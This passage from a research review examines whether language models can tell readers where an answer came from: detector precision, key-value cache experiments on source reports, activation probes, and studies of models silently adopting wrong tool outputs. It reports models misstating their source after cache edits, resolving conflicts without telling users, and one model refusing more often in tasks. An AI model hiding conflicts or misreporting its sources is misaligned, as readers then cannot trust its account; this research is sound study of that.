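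The detector's useful information came from what the model would have predicted without the passages. The model's confidence in a number with the passages present did not indicate whether the number came from them or from recall. The detector therefore mainly measures what the model knows, as a closed-book test does. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the disputed numbers without the passages, but when the passages were changed, it followed them in 191 of those cases. Knowing a fact did make recall more likely (13.2% of claims, compared with 2.9% for facts it could not produce). Among the facts the model knew, the detector's score dropped to 0.65.

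Classifiers that read a model's internal activations have scored higher in other tests, with an F1 of up to 0.96 in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026).

### When is a warning worth showing?

A developer could still use an imperfect detector to mark suspicious claims. Whether this helps depends on its precision, *p*, the share of marked claims that really came from recall. Count a false alarm as costing 1, and let *c* be the cost of missing a recalled claim. A correct warning saves *c* and a false one costs 1, so the average gain from each warning is

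*p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × 1 = *p*(1 + *c*) − 1

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 45%, on Qwen2.5-14B, which means 55 of every 100 warnings would be false alarms.

| Cost of a miss (*c*) | Precision needed | Net gain from 100 warnings at 45% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 − 55 = −10 |
| 3 | 25% | 135 − 55 = 80 |
| 5 | 17% | 225 − 55 = 170 |

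Precision is low mainly because recalled claims are uncommon. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims came from recall, and a detector catches 60% of them while wrongly marking 20% of the others. It would mark about 49 recalled claims and 184 sourced ones, so its precision would be only 21%.

When misses and false alarms counted equally, warnings did not reduce the total error for any of the six models. When a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm, warnings reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by 7% or less for the others. If misses count heavily enough, a detector becomes unnecessary. Marking every claim from Qwen2.5-7B would have a precision of 8.2%, which is better than giving no warnings once a miss counts more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm.

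The calculation assumes that a correct warning prevents all the harm from the mistake. But readers who open the cited page will often find the claim there and feel reassured, so the warning would have to direct them to an independent source.

Even a low rate adds up over a long report. If a report has 20 independent claims, each with an 8.2% chance of coming from recall, the chance that none of them did is 0.918²⁰, or about 18%. At the 4.6% rate that Qwen2.5-7B showed with the smallest changes, it would be about 39%.

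Real errors are probably not independent. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) gives figures for a related problem, citations that misrepresent their sources. One Claude Sonnet model averaged 12.7 citations per response, and 13.1% of its citations misrepresented their sources. If these errors were independent and every response had the average number of citations, about 83% of responses would contain at least one error, but only 62.9% did. If recalled claims cluster in the same way, more than 18% of the 20-claim reports would contain none, and the rest would contain more on average.

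## Can a model say where its answer came from?

A reader who doubts a citation can ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Asking takes one extra question and is possible even with closed models, but a model can reply fluently without any access to how it produced the answer. In experiments on four open models, these replies, called source reports, depended on what the models had computed while answering. It is still unclear whether the reports showed that a model had used the document or only that the document contained the answer.

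### Accurate reports and grounded reports

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out criteria for judging a model's reports about its own internal states. A report must be accurate, and it must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes changed. A model may accurately call itself "a transformer-based language model" because training taught it to, without inspecting anything. Similarly, a model could answer "from the document" whenever it has a document. That answer would often be right, but it would be wrong in the cases that matter most to the reader, when the model had ignored the document.

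The influence must also be internal, so it can't run through the model's written output. It doesn't count if a model rereads its answer "Tokyo", recalls that the capital of France is Paris, and concludes that "Tokyo" must have come from the document, because any reader could make the same deduction.

Other tests of self-knowledge give reasons to doubt that a model can say where its answer came from. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The predictions had almost no correlation with what the models did (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). As mentioned earlier, Zhou and colleagues found that frontier models could barely tell whether a user's suggestion had changed their answers. Models seem better at remembering whether they read or generated a word. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B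 got this right at least 94% of the time, although Gemma-3-12B fell to chance when the trials followed one another in a single conversation. But the words a model had generated could still be in its input, so it could look them up, which it can't do for the origin of a fact.

### The key-value cache

A model processes text one token at a time. At each token, every layer computes and stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. At later tokens, the model uses the stored keys to work out which earlier tokens matter, then uses those tokens' values. This store, the key-value cache, saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

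The stored numbers depend on all the preceding text. The numbers stored for the word "France" in a question differ depending on whether the question follows the Paris document or the snow document. The stored numbers can also encode conclusions. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes prompts in which a status of "shipped" meant that the right action was "deny". The models stored that conclusion at positions after the status and used it to choose the action.

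Afendulev and colleagues used this to study models' reports of where their answers came from. They could keep every visible word the same and change only the numbers the model had stored while reading and answering.

### Three explanations for a source report

They considered three ways in which a model might produce its report:

- It rereads the document and checks whether the answer is there.
- It judges whether the answer fits its own knowledge.
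- It reads a trace that it left in the cache while answering.

Each explanation predicts something different if a researcher edits the cache after the model has answered but before it reports the source.

| Explanation | If the document changes | If the question's and answer's cache entries come from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads the document | Report changes | Report stays the same |
| Judges the answer | Report stays the same | Report stays the same |
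| Reads a trace | Report stays the same | Report follows the other run |

The experiments started from 155 candidate facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. Each fact had seven one-sentence documents, of which one was true, two were false, two were about something else and two were neutral filler. All seven had the same number of tokens, so every later word sat at the same position and the researchers could copy cache entries from one run to another. They tested the OLMo and Qwen3 models introduced earlier, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. After answering, the model had to name the source as "context" (the document) or "knowledge".

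Afendulev and colleagues first changed the document. After a model had read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", they deleted the document's cache entries, or replaced them with those of a document about a different country, and then asked the model for its source. None of the four models ever changed the source it reported. The models could still read the replacement, because they quoted it correctly every time. Likewise, a model that had recalled "Paris" still reported "knowledge" after the researchers inserted a document giving Paris as the answer.

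They then paired runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents. In one run, the model had the Paris document and reported "context". In the other, it had the snow document and reported "knowledge". When they copied the question's and answer's cache entries from one run to the other, the model's report always matched the run the entries came from. A model given only the snow document now reported that "Paris" had come from the document. Copying entries between runs of the same kind changed nothing.

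The results were nearly as clear with Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the copied entries. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found something similar in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which was asked whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When the researchers replaced the cache entries for the user's message with entries from another prompt, the model wrongly reported that someone else had.

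A copied trace could even make a model give a plainly false account of where its answer came from. In one test, after the models had read and repeated "Tokyo", Afendulev and colleagues replaced only the question's cache entries with those from a run with neutral filler. Qwen3-8B then attributed "Tokyo" to its own knowledge every time, and OLMo-3-7B did so 90.4% of the time. The rates were lower for the larger models, at 68.3% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 25.8% for Qwen3-32B.

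### Finding the trace

Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the cache that affected the model's report. On the two smaller models, they averaged the stored values from runs with a supporting document and subtracted the average from runs with an irrelevant one. This gave a direction for each layer, which they could add to the cache to push the report towards "context" or subtract to push it towards "knowledge". They calculated the directions on some kinds of fact and tested them on others.

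Changes along the fitted directions, at three times the size of the natural difference, reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports with all four types of document. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. At the natural size, the fitted directions reversed only 0% to 42.6% of reports, depending on the model and document. The near-total reversal therefore depends on exaggerating the difference, which could push the model into a state it never reaches by itself.

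To avoid this problem, the researchers ran another test in which they copied only the components of the keys and values along the fitted directions from one run to another, at their actual size. This reversed 97.9% of reports on OLMo-3-7B and 100% on Qwen3-8B. When they copied everything except those components, at most 1.1% of reports changed. A limited part of the cache therefore carried nearly all of the effect.

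These results show that the models' reports of where an answer came from draw on something the models computed earlier. They are evidence against the idea that models produce these reports only by rereading the document and judging the answer, though both processes may contribute to that earlier computation.

### Used or merely available?

Afendulev and colleagues kept a run only if its answer and its first report were the ones they expected. Between 92% and 100% of runs passed, depending on the model and type of document, except when OLMo-3-7B was given irrelevant facts. It then passed only 81% to 82% of the time, and most of its failures were refusals to answer. The filter suits their purpose, because they needed to know what each report was before they tried to change it. But it removes the cases where the model misreported its source, so we can't use the 100% figures to estimate how often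 source reports are right.

The pass rates look more like a measure of accuracy, except for the Paris document, where nobody can tell from the answer where it came from. A model that reports "context" there has met the researchers' expectation, but nobody knows whether the report is true.

The trace has the same ambiguity, because it could record either that the answer was available in the document or that the model used it. Comparing supporting documents with irrelevant ones can't separate these possibilities, since a supporting document contains the answer and the model probably uses it. If the trace records only that the answer was available, a reader learns little more from a report of "context" than from finding the answer in the document herself.

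Much of the trace forms while the model processes the question, before it writes the answer. On three of the four models, copying only the question's entries changed 75% to 100% of reports in runs with the same answer, while copying only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. On OLMo-3.1-32B, changing the report sometimes required copying both. The early part of the trace might record that the document covers the question, or it might reflect the selection of a source already under way.

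Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by keeping the false document fixed and changing the instruction. One prompt told the model to use the document, so it answered "Tokyo", and the other told it to prefer its own knowledge, so it answered "Paris". They calculated a new direction from this contrast, after subtracting the effect the instructions had with an irrelevant document.

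On Qwen3-8B, applying this direction to the answer's entries turned 100% of "context" reports into "knowledge" with false documents and 77.3% with true ones. It almost never turned "knowledge" reports into "context". The document was the same under both instructions, so the trace probably contains more than whether a relevant document was present. But the two answers were different words, and only one matched the document, so the direction could reflect the words themselves or whether the answer agreed with the document.

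The strongest sign that the trace is connected to actual use comes from editing the cache while the model answers. Edits using the original directions changed which source supplied the answer in 51% to 85% of cases, even though the instruction favoured the other source. Random directions did so in at most 4.1% of cases, except in one condition on OLMo-3-7B, where they did so in 24%. So the directions that change the reports also affect which source the model uses, but this doesn't show that an ordinary report describes that choice correctly.

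These results all come from short conversations with one question, one document and one wording of the question about where the answer came from. The experiments did not test whether a model can report the sources of a long answer that draws on several pages and on recall.

### Reading the origin from activations

A developer with access to a model's activations could train a classifier, called a probe, to predict an answer's origin from them instead of asking the model. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. To train it, the developer needs examples whose origin is already known.

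*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts that contained a false statement. For example, the model read that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan and then completed a sentence about his citizenship. "Japan" counted as coming from the prompt, and the model's usual answer counted as recall. The best probe identified the source correctly 87% of the time on Pythia-1.4B, where guessing would score 50%. As expected, probes on the first token of the prompt did no better than chance, because the false claim had not yet appeared.

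These probes were trained only on contradictions, so they may have learned how a model resolves conflicts that ordinary documents seldom present. Their accuracy also varied with the sample of examples, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer avoided contradictions by building AttriWiki, a collection of examples in which the answer has only one possible origin. They used three prompts to test whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing it. If it could, they removed every mention of the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

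The table gives results for the linear probe, which combines activations from all layers. Most of the scores are F1, which here averages performance on read and recalled answers.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New AttriWiki examples | 0.91–0.96 |
| The same collection, using only the text of the passages | 0.65–0.67 |
| Two other question sets, SQuAD and WebQuestions | 92% to over 99% correct |
| Known facts with an unrelated passage | 92% labelled as recalled |
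| Unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer | 0.72 |
| Contradictions like those of Tighidet and colleagues | 0.77–0.81 |

The text-only result matters because a probe may be picking up clues in the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that studies of probes often leave out a text-only comparison. In AttriWiki, the wording of a passage was enough to predict some of the answers, but the activations were much more informative.

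The high scores on other question sets are limited evidence that Brink and colleagues' probe identifies where an answer came from. Every answer in the SQuAD test came from a passage that the model needed, and the WebQuestions test had no passages, so a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have scored perfectly on both. The test with unrelated passages shows that their probe detected more than the presence of a passage.

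But in the training examples, the passage contained the answer whenever the model had to read it and lacked the answer whenever the model had to recall it. A probe could therefore learn to detect whether the answer was available in the passage rather than whether the model used it, which is the same problem as before. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer, the linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's score fell nearly to chance, so both probes relied partly on whether the answer was present.

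The contradictions are a better test of which source the model is using, because every prompt contains an answer that the model could copy. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on them without being trained on any, while a probe trained on them with Tighidet and colleagues' method scored 0.64 to 0.76. This suggests that the activations contain some information about which source the model is using.

When a model could have either read or recalled the answer, as with the Paris document, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe doesn't just detect which facts the model knows. That inference is reasonable, but the share of answers that actually came from the passage is unknown. A developer would need to train a new probe for each model, and the method works poorly for text that doesn't centre on a name.

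### Documents the model saw in training

A retrieved page may also have been in the model's training data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, ran nine models with and without a document and measured how the activations differed at the last token of the prompt. They then tested whether this difference could be used to tell if the document had been in the training data.

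Their method scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on AUROC, the measure used earlier for detectors, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that used only the probability the model assigned to the document's text scored 0.55 to 0.60. Their method scored almost the same without the features based on the model's output, so nearly all the useful information was in the activations.

The method shows at most that recall was possible. Even a perfect score would not show where an answer came from, as the researchers stress, and the same is true of the similar test by Trinh and colleagues.

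It may not show even that, because the documents from the training data came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the others came from after February 2018. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that people can often separate such collections by date without using a model. Yu and colleagues matched documents by topic and the scores changed little, but matching topics doesn't remove clues about dates.

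It is also uncertain whether the method transfers to new data. It scored 0.84 to 0.97 on excerpts from books, but the researchers refitted it on those excerpts. The scores therefore show that the procedure works on books, but not that an already fitted detector would work on new data. On a third collection, MIMIR, the method scored at chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's two groups coming from different kinds of text, which is a strange explanation because that difference should make the groups easier to separate.

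### Why output probabilities can miss the origin

The success of probes seems to conflict with Abbas and colleagues' finding that, when the passages are present, a model's confidence in a number doesn't indicate where the number came from. On five of their six models, confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.58 at separating recalled claims from sourced ones. They conclude that a detector that reads the model's state as it answers is "reading the wrong quantity".

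However, their evidence covers only output probabilities, and they acknowledge that they did not test activations. A model may be 95% sure that a film dates from 1977 because it read the year or because it remembers it, and the probability is the same either way. The activations contain much more than the next-word prediction, so they could still differ between the two cases.

*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) studies a component of a model's activations that has little direct effect on the choice of the next word. Scrambling this component in a few layers of Qwen3-8B reduced how often the model favoured the passage's answer from 88% to 37% on one set of contradictions, but only from 98% to 85% on another. The model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions without a passage hardly changed. Information that affects whether a model follows a passage can therefore be in a part of the activations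 that has little direct effect on its output probabilities.

The two tests also differ in difficulty. Most AttriWiki examples are easy in one respect, because only one source could have supplied the answer. Many of the claims in Abbas and colleagues' test could have come from either source, and even their best detector did poorly on facts the model already knew. Both studies used versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so researchers could try an AttriWiki probe on the 220 claims whose numbers the model could produce without a passage. A high score there would be much better evidence that activations show which source a model used, not just which sources it had.

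## Do models say so when a source contradicts what they know?

If a document gives the wrong dose of a drug and the model recalls the right one, the reader needs to know that the two disagree. Models often don't mention the disagreement unless asked. In a test of five small open models, none of 120 annotated responses mentioned that a tool had contradicted the model's own knowledge. In a different test, five stronger models from 2026 pointed out the contradiction in about a third of their responses. There is less evidence on whether telling models to report contradictions works, because most tests record only which answer the model gave, not whether it added a warning.

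### Four combinations of right and wrong

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) gave models factual questions along with the output of a tool, such as a database lookup. One question asked which actor played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series MASH. Without a tool, one model correctly answered Harry Morgan. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model changed its answer to match.

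Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, identified conflicts by comparing a model's answers with and without a tool, but this comparison doesn't show which answer is right. Varlamov and colleagues later used 542 questions with verified answers, chose the tool's output themselves, and recorded each model's answer without the tool. They could therefore sort every case into one of four combinations, according to whether the tool's output was right and whether the model's own answer was right.

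| Model's own answer | Tool's answer | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give that answer |
| Right | Wrong | Keep its own answer |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool |
| Wrong | Wrong | Report the conflict and decline to answer |

In the last three rows, the model faces the same situation, a tool output that differs from its own answer. It has to work out which of the two is wrong to pick the right response, but it only has to notice the disagreement to report it. Two of the paper's authors judged 100 conflicts without knowing which combination each belonged to, and almost always wanted the assistant to mention the disagreement.

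Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, provide evidence that noticing a conflict is easier than resolving it. They measured how much a set of supplied facts changed Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the first word of its answer. On average, the change was larger when the facts were wrong than when they were right. But when the facts were wrong, the change was about the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). A large change therefore suggests a conflict but doesn't show whether the facts or the model's own answer is right.

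### Silence by default

The four instruction-tuned models in the MemToC test mostly repeated whatever the tool returned. The percentages in the table are averages over three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool when its own answer was wrong | Repeated a wrong tool when its own answer was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 |
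| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 |

The first column probably overstates how readily the models abandon what they know. The closed-book prompt required a best guess, so some of the right answers may have been lucky. When a pilot version allowed "UNKNOWN", Qwen2.5-7B declined 104 of 107 questions. Dropping a guess that a database contradicts is sensible, though the model could still mention the guess.

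In the 120 responses to wrong tool outputs that Varlamov and colleagues checked by hand, no model said that the output contradicted what it knew. Two annotators read 24 responses from each of the four models and 24 from Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning. A response counted as acknowledging the contradiction only if it referred to the model's own knowledge, so a complaint that the output didn't fit the question was not enough. With none in 120, the true rate for cases like these is probably below 3%. In an earlier version of the benchmark, 11 of 118 responses counted, but the questions and the labelling rule have both changed since then.

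The standard prompt instructs the model to use the output "together with your judgment" and to end with a line containing its answer. It has no instruction to report a disagreement. The 120 responses almost certainly came from this prompt, because they include responses from the untuned Llama model, which wasn't tested with other prompts. The result therefore shows that these models don't report disagreements by default, not that they ignore an instruction to report them.

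Lack of knowledge explains only some of the cases in which a model doesn't point out a contradiction. In a small follow-up, Varlamov and colleagues used a method that turns a model's activations into a ranking of possible words. When the models gave the tool's wrong answer, their own right answer typically ranked first for Llama-3.1-8B and second for Gemma-2-9B. For Qwen2.5-7B it typically ranked below 26,000th, so the method found no sign of it.

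A model may also fail to mention a conflict during a task even though it recognises the conflict when asked. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested this by instructing models to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked whether the personas were compatible, models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When given a task instead, they called the personas incompatible in 7% of responses, mentioned some tension in another 43%, and mentioned none in the other half. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports evidence from a Qwen model that choosing between disagreeing documents and disclosing the disagreement correspond to separate internal states.

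Sometimes the response format has no place for a warning. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 1,383 runs in which an agent's stored notes about a user conflicted with the instructions for a task. The agents did not mention the conflict in 89.0% of runs, stated it in 5.1%, and stopped to ask in 5.9%. In 887 runs the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and 98.8% of those calls had no accompanying text. Developers who want warnings from such an agent have to include a place for them in the response format.

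### What one added sentence changes

Varlamov and colleagues then added one of three short instructions to the standard prompt:

- **Warning:** tool outputs may be wrong or out of date, so weigh them against your own knowledge.
- **Source assessment:** if you are confident and the tool contradicts you, trust yourself, and otherwise follow the tool.
- **Abstain and flag:** if the output conflicts with your own knowledge, "state the discrepancy explicitly in one sentence", and answer "UNKNOWN" if you can't tell which side is right.

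The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B with one wording of the rest of the prompt.

| Added instruction | Kept a right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool | Declined to answer after a tool error | Repeated a wrong tool when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 71.4 |
| Warning | 21.0 | 75.1 | 16.4 | 65.3 |
| Source assessment | 50.6 | 79.4 | 29.7 | 60.9 |
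| Abstain and flag | 12.3 | 23.5 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

Averaged over all three wordings, Llama-3.1-8B kept its right answers 13 points more often with the warning and 32 points more often with source assessment. It also followed right tool outputs less often, by 7 points with the warning and 9 with source assessment. Both made the model answer much more often after the tool returned only an error message, which is risky because it could answer only about 30% of the questions correctly from recall.

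Whether a prompt produces more right answers depends on how often the model is right when it and the tool disagree. Let *q* be the share of conflicts in which the model is right, counting only those where one side is right. If a prompt gains *g* points when the model is right and loses *l* points when the tool is right, the overall change is

*g* × *q* − *l* × (1 − *q*)

This is positive when *q* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). With the figures in the table, source assessment gives a net gain when the model is right in more than 17% of these conflicts (8.4/49.7), and the warning does when the model is right in more than 52% (12.7/24.4). Abstain and flag would require the model to be right in more than 95%. More generally, Pham Van and Tran prove that any fixed rule for choosing between two sources does well in some settings and worse in others, depending on how often the source is right.

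However, counting right answers is an unfair way to judge the third instruction, since its purpose is to inform the reader. Its first rule asks the model to state the discrepancy, and its second allows the model to withhold an answer. Llama-3.1-8B followed a tool that was right much less often, but in those cases its own answer was a wrong guess, so it may have been unable to tell which side was right, in which case the prompt asked for "UNKNOWN".

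The drop from 88% to 24% therefore doesn't show that reporting conflicts makes a model less useful. A prompt could require the sentence about the discrepancy and still ask for the most likely answer, but Varlamov and colleagues did not test such a prompt. They also don't report how often the models wrote the required sentence, which would be the most direct measure of compliance.

The same instruction affected the other models quite differently. Mistral-7B kept 43.3% of its right answers when the tool gave a wrong one, up from 10.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 1.5%, down from 11.9%. Both models followed the tool far less often when it was right. Gemma-2-9B had the smallest drop in following correct tools, from 80.2% to 58.4%.

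### The same fact in a different wrapper

The share of right answers a model kept varied by 7 to 15 points across wordings of the standard prompt that meant the same thing, which is as large as most of the differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B came first of the four with one wording and last with another, so the models can't be ranked from this test. Eleven of the 12 combinations of model and added instruction raised the share of right answers kept on average, but only three did so reliably with every wording.

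The standard prompt includes a sentence telling the model that it can't call the tool again. Although this sentence doesn't mention trust, when Varlamov and colleagues deleted it, Llama-3.1-8B followed correct tool outputs 9.3 percentage points less often, while its resistance to wrong ones hardly changed.

They also presented the same value as a snippet from a document search instead of a tool's output. When both the snippet and the model's own answer were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the snippet's answer 35 points less often than the tool's, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear difference. But Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also followed right answers less often when they came from a snippet, by 25 and 12 points respectively. Llama-3.1-8B had become less likely to accept any value from a snippet, right or wrong, while Qwen2.5-7B had become somewhat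 better at rejecting wrong values in particular. A developer who tests a prompt on pasted documents may therefore underestimate how often the same model will accept a wrong answer from a tool.

### Training models to choose better

Varlamov and colleagues also fine-tuned the four instruction-tuned models and tested them on questions that were not in the training data. Half of the training examples had a right tool output and half had a wrong one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models to produce the right answer in each case, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained them to prefer it to a specific wrong answer. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

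| Model | SFT: kept right answers | SFT: followed right tools | DPO: kept right answers | DPO: followed right tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.3 | No clear change | +5.8 | No clear change |
| Gemma-2-9B | +17.0 | +5.6 | +9.3 | No clear change |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No gain | +5.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mistral-7B | +41.8 | −27.6 | +6.0 | −4.5 |

SFT made Gemma-2-9B better at telling correct tool outputs from incorrect ones. Mistral-7B mostly became less likely to accept tool outputs in general, and its rate of declining to answer after a tool error fell by 57.7 percentage points. The researchers' standard was that a model keep more of its right answers without a detectable loss when the tool was right. Only the SFT version of Gemma-2-9B met that standard with each of the three wordings separately.

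Some of the improvement carried over to a separate set of science questions. After DPO, Gemma-2-9B kept 78.1% of its right answers when a tool gave a wrong value, up from 66.9%. DPO also lowered the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 28.2% to 20.6%. The training rewarded choosing the right answer but did not reward mentioning the disagreement, so there is no reason to expect these models to warn readers more often.

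### Writing out both answers before deciding

A prompt can also require the model to compare the two sources in writing. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, call their version context-driven decomposition. It has five steps, illustrated here with the Tokyo document:

1. Extract the answer that the document implies (Tokyo).
2. State your own answer (Paris).
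3. Compare the two (they conflict).
4. Find the claim behind the conflict and check it against established history or science (Tokyo is the capital of Japan).
5. Give the most reliable answer (Paris).

They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions whose passages had been altered with swapped names, logical contradictions, shifted dates or distracting evidence. One control prompt also had five steps, but the first four were pointless tasks, such as restating the question and listing names, to check whether a longer response alone would help. Another, the conflict-aware prompt, told the model to use the passage unless it seemed to conflict with well-established facts, and in that case to favour the more reliable information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

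| Prompt | Swapped names | Logical contradictions | Average of all four alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passage | 58.4 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| Length-matched steps | 42.4 | 32.0 | 40.1 |
| Conflict-aware | 79.3 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| Context-driven decomposition | 88.0 | 83.2 | 78.1 |

A prompt that simply told the model to watch for conflicts produced about 70% of the improvement (10.5 of 15.1 points). The five steps improved results further for swapped names and contradictions, but made no clear difference for shifted dates or distracting evidence. Part of this further gain may come from writing out intermediate reasoning, which the simpler prompt told the model not to do.

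The length-matched control is also a flawed comparison. Its last step told the model to answer from the passage, which was wrong for this task, and some of its low score may reflect answers in the wrong format. Removing individual steps from the full prompt gives better evidence that their content matters. The average fell to 66.0% without the comparison in step 3 and to 65.1% without step 4.

On unaltered passages, the five steps lowered accuracy from 84.9% with the ordinary prompt to 67.2%. By the same reasoning as before, they would produce more right answers only if more than about 54% of passages were bad (17.7/32.8). Chen and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a prompt for everyday use. They also tried using the five steps only when a separate check found a strong contradiction, which happened in 30% of cases. Accuracy on the altered passages was then 68.5%,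 barely better than the 67.5% they would expect from choosing the cases at random.

Another weakness of step 2 is that the model gives its "own" answer with the passage already in the prompt. If the passage has led it to say "Tokyo", steps 1 and 2 will agree and the conflict won't show. In the *DisentQA* experiments, the model's stated recalled answer also shifted with the passage. A separate closed-book question, as in the MemToC test, would avoid the problem but require another call.

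Models can still use some of what they know after seeing the source. Pham Van and Tran had models write short notes that confirmed, contradicted or added to the supplied facts, and gave each note a confidence estimate based partly on how often the model repeated it over six attempts. They tested questions that each model could answer by itself. When the supplied facts were wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered correctly only 8.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge, but 67.0% with the notes. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 12.0% to 32.2%. The system's answer also sets out what each source says before choosing between them, so a reader can see the disagreement.

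Context-driven decomposition doesn't guarantee that the reader will learn of a contradiction. The prompt includes an instruction to mark off a short final answer, and Chen and colleagues graded only whether that answer was correct. An application that displayed only the marked part would show the reader "Paris" but not that the document was wrong.

If an application showed the steps, they might not explain the answer. Chen and colleagues added a sentence to each model's reasoning, stating that the model would trust the passage completely and that there was no conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, so its answers depended heavily on the written reasoning, although the added sentence was partly an instruction. The same sentence changed the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 by no more than 7% in relative terms. These models' answers seem to have depended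 little on the conclusions they wrote down, even though the five steps had raised their accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points over the ordinary prompt.

### Do larger and newer models speak up more?

Larger models aren't always more likely to challenge a source. The one larger model that Varlamov and colleagues tested, a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B, kept only 21% of its right answers when a tool gave a wrong one. That was more than any of the smaller instruction-tuned models kept, but the larger model was also more likely than most of them to repeat a wrong tool output when it had no right answer of its own. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that stronger open models deferred more than weaker ones did to a specialised classifier offered as a tool.

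Newer models also accept many wrong tool outputs. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the tool results given to 14 models, which adopted the false result 68.0% of the time on average when it came from a web search. In their reasoning, the models sometimes questioned the result or even gave the right answer. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a tool's output was spatially impossible, and none of eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, challenged it. That may reflect poor spatial reasoning more than unwillingness to object. In earlier tests by Jeripity Venkata, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always accepted a lone false sentence, but the tests counted only which answer the models gave, not whether they objected.

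Luo and colleagues tested whether 2026 models mention a conflict between a document and their own recall. They used questions that all five models could answer correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Each model then read a document arguing for a wrong answer, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and chose an option. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the justification pointed out the conflict.

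In Luo and colleagues' test, models flagged the conflict about a third of the time. GPT-5.4 did so most often, well ahead of the other four. The earlier rate was none in 120, but the tests differ too much to credit the increase to better models. Luo and colleagues asked for a justification, which invites comment on the evidence, and they used different questions and longer texts. The behavior was also not new in 2026, since Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024, objected to a quarter of the altered passages in *Cited but Unused*.

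Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification that a user would read. Claude Sonnet 5 did the opposite. All five models were much more likely to keep their own answer when they mentioned the conflict, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and then chose the document's answer anyway. Luo and colleagues regard such cases as failures to resolve the conflict, though mentioning it is still better for readers than leaving it out, because they know to check the answer.

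In the practical tasks described earlier, GPT-5.4 usually did what the user asked and was the most likely to correct the error in the process, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. The models flagged conflicts about as often when the stakes were higher, for example when the task involved a hospital protocol rather than personal study notes. They also occasionally flagged a conflict when the document was correct, so a warning doesn't always mean the document is wrong.

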